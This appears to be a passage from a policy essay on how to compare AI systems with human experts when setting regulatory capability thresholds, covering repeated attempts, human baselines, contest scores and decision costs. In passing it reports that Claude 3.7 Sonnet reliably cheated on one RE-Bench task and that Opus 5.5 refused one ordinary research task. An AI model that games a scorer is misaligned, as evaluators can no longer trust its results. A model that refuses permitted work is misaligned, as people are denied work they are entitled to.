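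The experiment shows that a regulator shouldn't treat a high error rate over many steps as a permanent limit. If a developer can divide a dangerous task into small steps with answers that software can compare or check, a system that would almost never complete the task in one run may complete it reliably, at a few times the cost. For work that can't be divided this way, such as a legal case or a research project, the system's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes matters much more, and measurements of that ability are still poor.

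## Which performance of the human experts to compare with

Human experts also perform better on some attempts than on others. In the earlier example, the system with a 30% success rate overtook the expert with a 60% success rate when it had five tries and the expert had one. If both get five tries, the expert has a 99% chance of at least one success, against 83% for the system. The expert is also more reliable, with an 8% chance of succeeding on all five tries, against 0.2% for the system.

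On a single task, giving the expert and the AI the same number of independent tries never changes which one does better, because pass@k and pass^k both rise with the success rate on one try. The order can reverse only if they get unequal numbers of tries or the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an expert might always solve the 60% of tasks in his own field and never solve the rest. Extra tries don't help him, but an AI that solves every task 30% of the time would solve about 66% of them at least once in three tries.

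It is hard to measure a person's score over several tries. Someone who has worked on a task for a day remembers it, so their second try isn't fresh. They may do better because they learned something, or worse because they are tired. Algorithms don't have this problem. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that researchers can run an algorithm many times without worrying about fatigue. Testers who want five tries from people therefore usually need five people.

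### Many copies against one person

Giving the AI and the expert the same number of tries is not obviously fair. A company can run a program fifty times overnight, but it can't ask an expert to do the same job fifty times. If a rule is about what happens when people use a system, it makes sense to give each side the number of tries it would have in practice.

Costs in AI research show how unequal those numbers can be. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan experiments and interpret the results on eight research tasks. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The 24 experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282, so the price of one expert run would buy 32 runs of the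 model. If those prices applied to a task with a clear pass or fail, a system that succeeds only 3% of the time would match the 60% expert at equal cost, provided somebody could recognise the success.

The test favoured the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn took the best result from at least two experts on each task as the human baseline but averaged six runs for each model. Opus 5.5 still did better, and the expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since the model's average beat the best expert results, the experts would have been behind whether judged on peak or typical performance. However, the tasks were small and easy to score, so the result may not hold for research at the scale of a large laboratory.

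Another option is to compare many runs of a system with a team of experts that succeeds if any member does. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likens an AI system that generates several solutions and submits the strongest to a group of students who work separately and hand in only their best answer. The table shows how many tries the 30% system needs to match teams of 60% experts.

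| Experts, one try each | Chance that at least one succeeds | Tries the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3 |
| 2 | 84% | 6 |
| 3 | 94% | 8 |
| 5 | 99% | 13 |

The table assumes that the experts' failures are independent. But people with the same training often fail at the same tasks. If all five experts solve the same 60% of tasks, the team does no better than one of them.

Whether the team is the right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. Drug companies already employ many chemists on one problem, so a system that equals one chemist adds little to what they can do. A lone attacker can't hire five specialists, so a system that equals one specialist is a large gain for him, and a comparison with a team would hide it.

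### How testers make a human baseline

A human baseline depends on whom the testers recruit, how they pay them and what they do with failures. METR's time horizons are a good example because so many forecasts use them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR timed people on its original tasks. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. On most of these tasks, it paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

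According to the main text, the experts succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts, or 62%, apparently for a slightly smaller set of tasks. The success rate on the longest tasks was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failed attempts and rated each task by the average time of the successful ones.

Kwa and colleagues had reasons to drop the failed attempts. Some people seemed to give up because they were bored or interrupted, and others lacked the expertise for the task. The pay scheme also made it profitable to guess or quit early and move on to an easier task. Such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for a machine. But dropping them makes long tasks look shorter than they are. If four people finish a task in six hours and six others give up after ten, METR's method rates it as a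 six-hour task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this bias leads them to underestimate the models.

METR's headline comparison therefore counts an AI system's successes and failures but only the successes of people. Kwa and colleagues also tried counting people's failures, as they do for models. That produced the human horizon of about an hour and a half mentioned earlier, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper, so it had already passed the hired professionals by this method. By the usual method, it was far behind a professional with a full working day. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low. The truth probably lies between the results of the two methods, and a regulator who reads that a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours should know that METR's own experts often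 failed at tasks of that length.

It also matters which experts the testers choose. METR took several real faults from one of its own software projects and compared how long the project's maintainers and outside contractors took to fix them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. Both groups were experts by any ordinary definition, but the maintainers knew the code. So a system could be faster than any newcomer to a project and still be much slower than the person who built it.

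Other studies have similar weaknesses. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without written reasoning, recruited people through its authors' professional networks. The participants succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts, and again only the successful attempts counted toward the human times. Pay also matters, though perhaps not much. In *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people who answered questions alone or with a chatbot, one pilot offered bonuses for correct answers and another didn't. Average accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons.

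Testers also have to decide whether the experts may use AI. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let their experts use it to design experiments or interpret results. METR let people use AI tools on its hardest machine-learning tasks, and Kwa and colleagues think this may have raised the human scores. Letting experts use AI is closer to how they now work, but it raises the baseline with every new model, so a threshold based on it would keep getting harder to reach for the systems it is meant to catch.

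McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They want developers to report the number and qualifications of the human participants, how the testers recruited and motivated them, and how much time and which tools they had. Wherever possible, developers should also report human results with the same statistics as the model's, so a report that gives the model's best run would also give the best human result. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases.

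People with too little time, poor tools or weak incentives can set an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The baseline can also be too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a critic might dismiss a system for mistakes that real experts also make. If systems are restricted once they pass a capability threshold based on human performance, a low baseline leads to restrictions too early and an inflated one leads to them too late.

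### Competence and performance

Psychologists compare minds that show their abilities in different ways mainly by distinguishing competence from performance, and Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" without having forgotten how to conjugate "swim". Babies are clumsy and drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float in the air, so they probably expect it to fall.

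Firestone asks researchers to allow for such obstacles on both sides before they conclude that a person and a machine differ. He suggests three ways to do so:

- **Limit machines like people.** Some tiny changes to a picture fool image-recognition software but are invisible to people. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human eye first, the changes needed to fool the software also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.
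- **Limit people like machines.** Software that must choose from a fixed list of labels may call a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the software more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** A test that uses image fragments chosen for human eyes may put software at a disadvantage that disappears when the fragments are chosen for the software.

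One of Firestone's examples is about the number of tries. Image-recognition tests often count a machine as right if the correct label is among its top few answers, while people usually give only one. He proposes letting people list several answers too.

The argument supports giving the expert as many tries as the system when the question is about competence. An expert who makes a careless slip and later solves the same kind of problem has an ability that a single try would have missed. Excusing a system's nine failures as bad luck while judging the expert on one attempt would be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to obstacles that don't come from chance. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data, not as a failure.

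Making conditions harder for only one side also distorts the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to make them more like real research. Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12, slightly ahead of the experts, to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. More importantly, the experts could see the scoring method when they did the tasks, and nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

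Firestone accepts that continued failure is good evidence of missing competence once a test has removed the obvious obstacles. For example, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech. He learned some words but never the grammar.

The argument is less useful for someone who has to rely on the work. When a surgeon slips, the patient isn't helped by the fact that the surgeon knew what to do. Firestone wrote about whether machines process information as people do, which is a question about competence. A rule on dangerous abilities is also mostly about competence, but a hospital that wants to replace a specialist with an AI should compare how often each one slips.

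### What a contest score means

Contests seem to solve these problems because everyone gets the same tasks and the same time. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). This model and a Google system each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Some students had perfect scores.

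Terence Tao, who won a gold medal at the olympiad as a boy, explained on Mastodon why such scores are hard to compare. He imagined a team leader who changes the conditions for his students. The leader might give them days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use computers and textbooks. He might have all six students work on the same problem together, steer them away from dead ends, and submit only their best solution. If no solution was good enough, he could withdraw the team without telling anybody. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought that a team that would normally miss bronze might win gold under some of these conditions.

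Several of Tao's changes give one side more tries than the other. Submitting only the best of six solutions replaces a typical score with the highest of six, and silent withdrawal by teams that do badly selects the best results across teams in the same way. If ten companies enter and each has a 20% chance of a result worth announcing, the public has an 89% chance of hearing about at least one success and may never hear about the other entries. Tao also compared heavy computing to a machine that gives the students months of time during the exam.

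According to The Sizzle, he therefore warned against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" unless someone other than the competing teams chose the test method. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said that the organisers couldn't verify the methods, how much computing was used or whether people had helped.

AI systems reportedly earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. No student can have scored higher, but a perfect score doesn't show how often a system would repeat it. A system that solves each of the six problems in half of its attempts would get a perfect score 1.6% of the time with one attempt per problem. With ten attempts per problem and a reliable way to pick a correct one, it would get a perfect score 99% of the time. The results would list 42 points in either case. To tell the two cases apart, one would need to know the number of attempts, the method of selection,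 and whether there was a commitment before the exam to publish the result. Even then, the comparison would be with gifted teenagers who had trained for this kind of problem, and a professional mathematician might score lower than they do.

Attempts are easier to track in programming contests because an automatic judge accepts or rejects each program. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by Willison, the system's first answer was right on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. That makes 20 submissions, eight of them rejected. If only first submissions counted, the system would have solved 11 problems, as many as the best human team solved by the end of the contest.

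The extra submissions were within the rules. Human teams may also resubmit after a rejection, and teams are ranked by how many problems they solve and how quickly, according to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition*. So 12 against 11 is a fair contest result. But the judge identified wrong answers and allowed another try, whereas an engineer repairing a live system doesn't usually get a ninth try after eight failures.

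The visible submissions also leave out private attempts. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, generated solutions, and one model chose which to submit, so a "first answer" may already have been the best of many. Three students at one computer also discard ideas before they submit, but they can't write dozens of complete programs for every problem in five hours. At the 2025 programming olympiad for school students, OpenAI said its system had the same five hours and limit of 50 submissions as the students, and scored higher than all but 5 of 330, according to Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world's top programming competitions*. That limit also doesn't equalise the number of private attempts.

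### Why a match settled the question in chess and Go

People came to agree that machines had surpassed the best human players in chess and Go. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under normal tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to take the match. Judged by its best game, Deep Blue had already reached the champion's level, but hardly anyone thought it was the better player. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one.

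A match counts every game, and a player can win it without winning them all, so Lee's one victory didn't change the verdict. Both sides get the same number of tries under rules they accepted beforehand, and the rules of the game determine the winner. A series of games also limits the role of luck. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game, and no chance of a draw, has an 83% chance of winning at least one game in five but only a 16% chance of winning most of them. A match therefore compares the AI's typical performance with the human's.

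The matches were still short. A player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games against him 19% of the time. Kasparov also disputed the conditions in 1997, because Deep Blue's team could study his whole career while he had seen almost none of the computer's recent games, and IBM declined another match. Later results removed the doubt. A version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around the turn of 2017, and the chess champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to a commercial program in 2006 without winning a game. By then, the choice between the best game, the average game and the whole match no longer affected the answer, at least against opponents who played normally. (The tricks that later beat KataGo are a separate matter.)

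Most expert work has no equivalent of a chess match. A chess game starts from the same position every time, but a lawyer who has drafted a contract can't draft it again as if for the first time. With no opponent to beat, somebody has to judge the quality of the work, and judges disagree. Kasparov was known to be the best player from decades of rated games, but nobody knows who the best tax adviser is. Expert work can also take much longer than a chess game, with a research project lasting months rather than hours.

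The nearest substitute would give an expert and a system one try each at the same new tasks, and ask graders who don't know which result is whose to choose the better one. Each task would then count as one game. If graders preferred the system 60% of the time, the test would need about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the system was really ahead. At TasteVal's price for an expert run, the expert runs alone would cost about $1.4 million.

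## What a wrong verdict costs and how to write the rule

Even a careful comparison with experts can be wrong, and the harm depends on how people use the result. If a government is deciding whether to restrict a system because it performs like an expert in a dangerous field, overlooking a success does more harm, because somebody may then use the system to do what the testers thought it couldn't. Overlooking a failure is worse for a company deciding whether to give the system an expert's job, because nobody will redo the work.

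Suppose a system finds a serious flaw in a widely used program in 5 of 100 attempts. For a government worried about attackers, the five successes matter most, because an attacker can discard the failed attempts. A software company that wants the system to certify its code learns most from the 95 failures. The government may be right to restrict the system even though the company is right not to rely on it. Best-of-many scoring suits the government's decision, while the company needs a measure of how reliably the system performs.

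### How sure a regulator has to be

A regulator never knows for certain whether a system exceeds experts. Let q be the probability that it does, given the evidence. Let F be the cost of wrongly restricting a system that doesn't exceed them, and M the cost of missing one that does. Restricting the system then has an average cost of (1 − q)F, and leaving it alone has an average cost of qM. Restricting is cheaper when qM is larger than (1 − q)F, which means

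q > F / (F + M).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a wrong restriction (M = 9F), the bar for restricting a system is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance that it exceeds experts. With 100 systems at that bar, restricting them all would be a mistake for 90 of them on average, for a total harm of 90F. Leaving them all alone would lead to 10 misses on average, for a total harm of 10M, which is also 90F.

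The same formula applies to the company's decision, with the weights of the two errors reversed. If trusting an inadequate system is nine times as bad as turning away an adequate one, the company should trust the system only when it is more than 90% sure the system is adequate. If a regulator and a company both put that probability at 50%, the regulator would treat the system as an expert and the company would not.

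The regulator has to choose the score before using the formula, because q is the probability that the system beats the expert on that score. In the earlier example, the system succeeded in three of ten attempts and the expert succeeds 60% of the time. If the regulator begins by treating every success rate as equally likely, the ten results leave a 3% probability that the system's true rate is above 60%, which is below the 10% bar. But a user with five attempts and a good checker does better than the expert's single try whenever the system's rate is above 17%. The probability of that is about 90%, so the same results and the same bar give the opposite verdict. The regulator can choose between the two verdicts by asking what M consists of. If M is the harm done by people who can retry, q has to be the probability that such people would outdo the expert.

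### The objection that a low bar catches harmless systems

A 10% bar would restrict many useful systems that pose no danger. Among systems just above the bar, nine restrictions in ten would be mistakes, and each might deprive people of a good translator or programming assistant.

Part of the reply is that F already includes those losses. The bar is 50% when F equals M. If millions of people benefit from a system, F is large and the bar rises. M is large only for dangerous tasks, so outdoing experts at tax returns would not give a system a low bar.

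The restriction can also be mild. Registration might do a hundredth as much harm as a miss, which would justify it at a probability of about 1%. A ban that did a third as much harm as a miss would need a probability of 25%. This is a reason to have tiers, as Aguirre's proposal does, with light duties at low probabilities and severe ones at high.

The reply is weaker on the size of M, which is usually a guess. Somebody who puts M at 999 times F gets a bar of 0.1%, which is so low that hardly any test could clear a system. Somebody who puts M at half of F gets a bar of 67%. The formula shows where the two disagree but can't settle who is right. Whether the mistake can be undone, however, can be judged without guessing. A regulator can lift a mistaken restriction after further tests, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Nobody can recall a model whose weights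 thousands of people have downloaded, so M should be higher for such a release.

### How many runs a claim needs

Showing that a system can't do something takes far more work than showing that it can. By the same calculation as for o3's 30 failures, 100 failures in a row still allow, at 95% confidence, a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so a user who makes 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A tester who makes no more attempts than a user therefore can't rule out that the user will probably succeed.

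To be 95% confident that the user's chance of success is below 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures, with no successes, for every attempt the user can make (ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95). For a user with 100 attempts, that is about 5,840 failures. At $300 an attempt, the limit in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, testing one task would cost about $1.75 million.

Testing a task in stages can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a system rarely succeeds. If a system fails all 100 attempts at each of two necessary stages, its success rate is at most about 3% on each. If the stages are independent, its success rate on the whole task is at most about 0.1%. The tester has to supply a completed first stage before testing the second, because the system would not reach it on its own.

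Confirming that a system is dependable also takes many runs. A failure rate below 1% takes 299 successes in a row to confirm, or 473 runs if one fails. Even good systems often fail this test. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time.

The developer also has to commit to the test beforehand. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time passes the 299-run test about 5% of the time. If its developer can take the test 20 times and report only one result, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least once, so a reported pass would be weak evidence that it is dependable.

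### What a threshold has to specify

Two regulators can reach the same verdict on a system only if the rule specifies the details shown to matter in the previous sections. The table gives draft versions of seven of these details for software security, with a separate version for each use of the verdict. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Rule for restricting a system | Rule for trusting a system |
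|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in copies of 50 widely used programs | Reviewing code drawn at random from the company's own projects |
| Budget | $5,000 per program, the price of a specialist's work | $20 per review |
| Attempts | As many as the budget buys | One |
| Success rate | At least one success on as many programs as the median specialist manages | At least 99%, shown by 299 reviews without a failure |
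| Checker | The attack works on a fresh copy | Two engineers who judge separately |
| Human comparison | Specialists with the same budget | Current reviewers, counting their failures |
| Conditions of testing | Refusals removed, best available tools, independent testers | The company's own setup, including unclear and hostile requests |

The budget and the number of attempts are separate entries because an attempt has no fixed size without a budget. The conditions differ because a malicious user chooses their own, while a company has to handle whatever questions its customers ask.

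The rule also needs a default for inconclusive tests. When M is nine times F in the decision formula, a regulator who can't get q below 10% should restrict the system until better evidence arrives. A company in the same position should keep a person in charge of the work.

### The coder definitions in the AI Futures forecasts

Forecasters have written some of the most detailed definitions of expert-level AI, because they need to know when a prediction has come true. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder" internally. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing to run 30 times as many copies of the coder as it has research engineers, and each copy would "on average" do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

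That definition specifies speed and cost in detail but gives no success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic add one when they connect the coder to METR's time horizons, requiring 80% reliability, a figure they call highly uncertain. They think the right level would be somewhat below 50% if the system's skills were as even as those of the human staff, partly because METR rates its tasks by the times of people who succeeded. The AI systems of the time had much more uneven skills, which pointed to 90% or more. They settled on 80% because they expect a superhuman coder to have more even skills than those systems, and because METR already publishes horizons at that level.

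The choice of reliability threshold can decide the verdict. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas will be years to decades, but the 90% horizon will be hours or days. If that forecast is right, a system could pass a rule about month-long tasks at 50% reliability and fail it by a wide margin at 90%.

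AI Futures Project later replaced its main milestone with the "automated coder". *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as a system that, using 5% of a company's computing, would be as productive on its own as all the company's human coders working without AI. The definition again includes no success rate or number of attempts. By April 2026 the team described the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

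That wording is useful because a company making this choice would have to account for everything, including failures, retries and the cost of checking. But no company faces the choice. In the comments on the forecast, published by the AI Futures Project, a reader pointed out that losing the engineers could be anything from a catastrophe to a saving, and that the definition doesn't specify where in that range the milestone lies. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness and said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which an auditor could at least check.

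The forecasters also disagree about what the definition requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year, while Lifland thinks it needs 125 years. Lifland attributes much of the gap to Kokotajlo's view that a lower success rate would be enough, and to different ways of counting time on tasks that many people share. Changing the requirement from one year to 125 moves the predicted date by only 14 months, because horizons grow faster and faster in their model. The gap would matter more for a legal threshold, because that acceleration is disputed. Neither figure can be tested at present, since a working year is 2,000 hours and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

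In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his figure from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should change their minds when they see new evidence, but a regulator who moved the threshold after seeing a particular system could be accused of targeting it.

By August the team had stopped relying mainly on horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, and Kokotajlo expects the automated coder to arrive at an uplift of about 20. Uplift avoids the choice between scores, because engineers' speed already reflects the combined effect of retrying, checking and discarding the system's work. But uplift is hard to measure. The update cites a METR study that found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low,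 and a survey of Anthropic's staff with an average of 4. Kokotajlo's own estimate is 2. A regulator can't base a threshold on a quantity that careful people estimate at anywhere from 1.04 to 4.

These definitions may come to matter outside forecasting. Kokotajlo's team has also published *Plan A*, a proposal that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss in connection with a possible agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. If such an agreement used the team's milestones, the two countries could argue over any gap in the wording.

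### A benchmark milestone with most of the details

Lifland and Jurkovic also use a narrower milestone that comes closer to a usable rule. It is an average score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research-engineering tasks that people worked on for up to eight hours. That score beats about 95% of the human runs, and Lifland and Jurkovic think the best human would average about the same.

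The criteria, taken from a forecasting survey, allow an AI system to produce many answers and keep the best. The stated reason is that the human participants could also see their scores as they worked. If people couldn't see their scores, keeping the best of many answers would count as an unfair advantage. The system's computing also may not cost more than a person would be paid for the same work.

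The cost rule also covers questions the system fails to solve. Suppose a test has ten questions that would cost people $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 to solve, and the system solves six. The tester adds up the costs of the six cheapest questions, which come to $2,100, then adds $600, the highest of those six costs, for each of the four unsolved questions. The system's total budget is therefore $4,500. Using the cheapest questions is strict, since the system may have solved more expensive ones.

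Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed by luck too easily for best-of-many scoring to be meaningful, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Even on the remaining tasks, conditions weren't equal. Both AI agents and human experts could consult the scoring program, but the agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour and the humans 3.4 times. Professional forecasters who contributed to the report expected that going from projects with such feedback to projects without it would take about 18 months of progress, while Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three. They all treat success with a perfect checker as an early stage of expert-level work.

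### Minimum results fixed before the test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, addresses trust in AI agents at banks and insurers. It proposes that a company publish a limited claim about each agent it uses, stating how independently the agent acts, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the American agency that supervises national banks.

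Testers would set minimum results, called floors, before running any tests. If the agent misses a safety floor, the company can't issue the profile, however good the average is. The draft also keeps the measures separate, so a high completion rate can't hide an unauthorised payment. The test plan sets the number of runs, with more where results vary or mistakes would do more harm.

The claim applies to the whole deployed system, meaning a particular model with its software, tools and access rights, and not to the model alone. It expires after a fixed period, or sooner if the company changes the model, adds tools or removes a control.

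Hsu and colleagues also check whether the stated conditions hold in practice. If a company claims that a person approves every important action, the testers examine how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit a proposal. They can also slip in wrong proposals to see whether the reviewer notices, and block them before they cause harm. If the reviewer approves everything by reflex, the agent counts as more independent than the company claimed.

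The table sets this draft beside the two coder definitions.

| Element | Superhuman coder (Lifland and Jurkovic) | Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Reliability profile (Hsu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All coding in the company's AI research | All the company's coding | One agent's permitted actions in one setting |
| Budget | 5% of the company's computing | 5% of the company's computing | Recorded if the agent has a limit |
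| Attempts | Not specified | Not specified | Set in the test plan |
| Success rate | 80%, but only in the forecast | 80%, but only in the forecast | Floors set before the test |
| Checker | Not specified | Not specified | Named evaluation tools, with thresholds |
| Human comparison | The company's best engineer | All its human coders, without AI | None |
| Conditions | The company's real work | The company's real work | Recorded, with an expiry date |

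The profile has fields for almost everything but sets no numbers, so two banks could fill it in with very different floors. It also doesn't compare agents with humans, because a bank needs to know whether an agent stays within its limits, regardless of whether an expert would do better. A regulator could also fix floors in advance, but it couldn't use the same ones, because a dangerous system that missed a floor would be exempt from a restriction.

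### One system under four rules

Suppose an AI system does three kinds of work. It finds an exploitable flaw in a copy of a program in 20% of attempts, compared with 50% for an expert. It breaks into a guarded network in 5% of attempts, compared with 30% for an expert, and half its failures alert the defenders and end the series of attempts. It correctly diagnoses rare illnesses from patients' records 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a specialist, but nobody can tell which diagnoses are right without further examination.

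Four regulators use different rules. The first restricts a system if its best of ten attempts beats the expert's single try, and the second if its single attempt does. The third restricts it if it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The fourth considers only dangerous tasks. For these, it uses the best of ten attempts where success is obvious and failures do no harm, and the chance of ever succeeding where a failure can end the series. The table shows the score under each rule and whether it triggers a restriction.

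| Rule | Flaw in a copied program | Guarded network | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten | 89%, yes | 40%, yes | Almost 100%, yes |
| Single attempt | 20%, no | 5%, no | 75%, yes |
| Five in a row | 0.03%, no | Almost 0%, no | 24%, no |
| Different scores for different tasks | 89%, yes | 9.5%, no | Not a dangerous task |

The best-of-ten rule catches the dangerous skill, but two of its three grounds for restricting a system are false positives. A network's alarm would stop most attackers long before their tenth try, and a doctor given ten diagnoses doesn't know which to believe. The rule would place the same restriction on a system that could only diagnose illnesses.

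The single-attempt rule restricts the system for the wrong reason, so the system's developer could remove the medical skill and release the rest, including the ability to find flaws. The dependability rule allows the release of the whole system, which is the worst of the errors if M is nine times F.

The fourth rule restricts the system only because of the flaws it can find. A hospital deciding whether to use the diagnoses without a doctor's review would apply a dependability test and, given the 24% result, decline. The fourth regulator's answer still depends on how many tries the expert gets. If the expert and the system each get ten tries, the expert finds a flaw 99.9% of the time and is ahead again. For an attacker with no access to an expert, even one expert try is a generous baseline.

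The fourth rule's weakness is that somebody has to sort the tasks, and a developer will argue that its system's best skill belongs with the guarded networks. The network verdict would reverse if fewer than about 12% of failures ended the series, because the system's chance of ever succeeding would then exceed the expert's 30%. If M is nine times F, the regulator should use the lenient score only if he is at least 90% sure that the share of failures that end the series is above that threshold.
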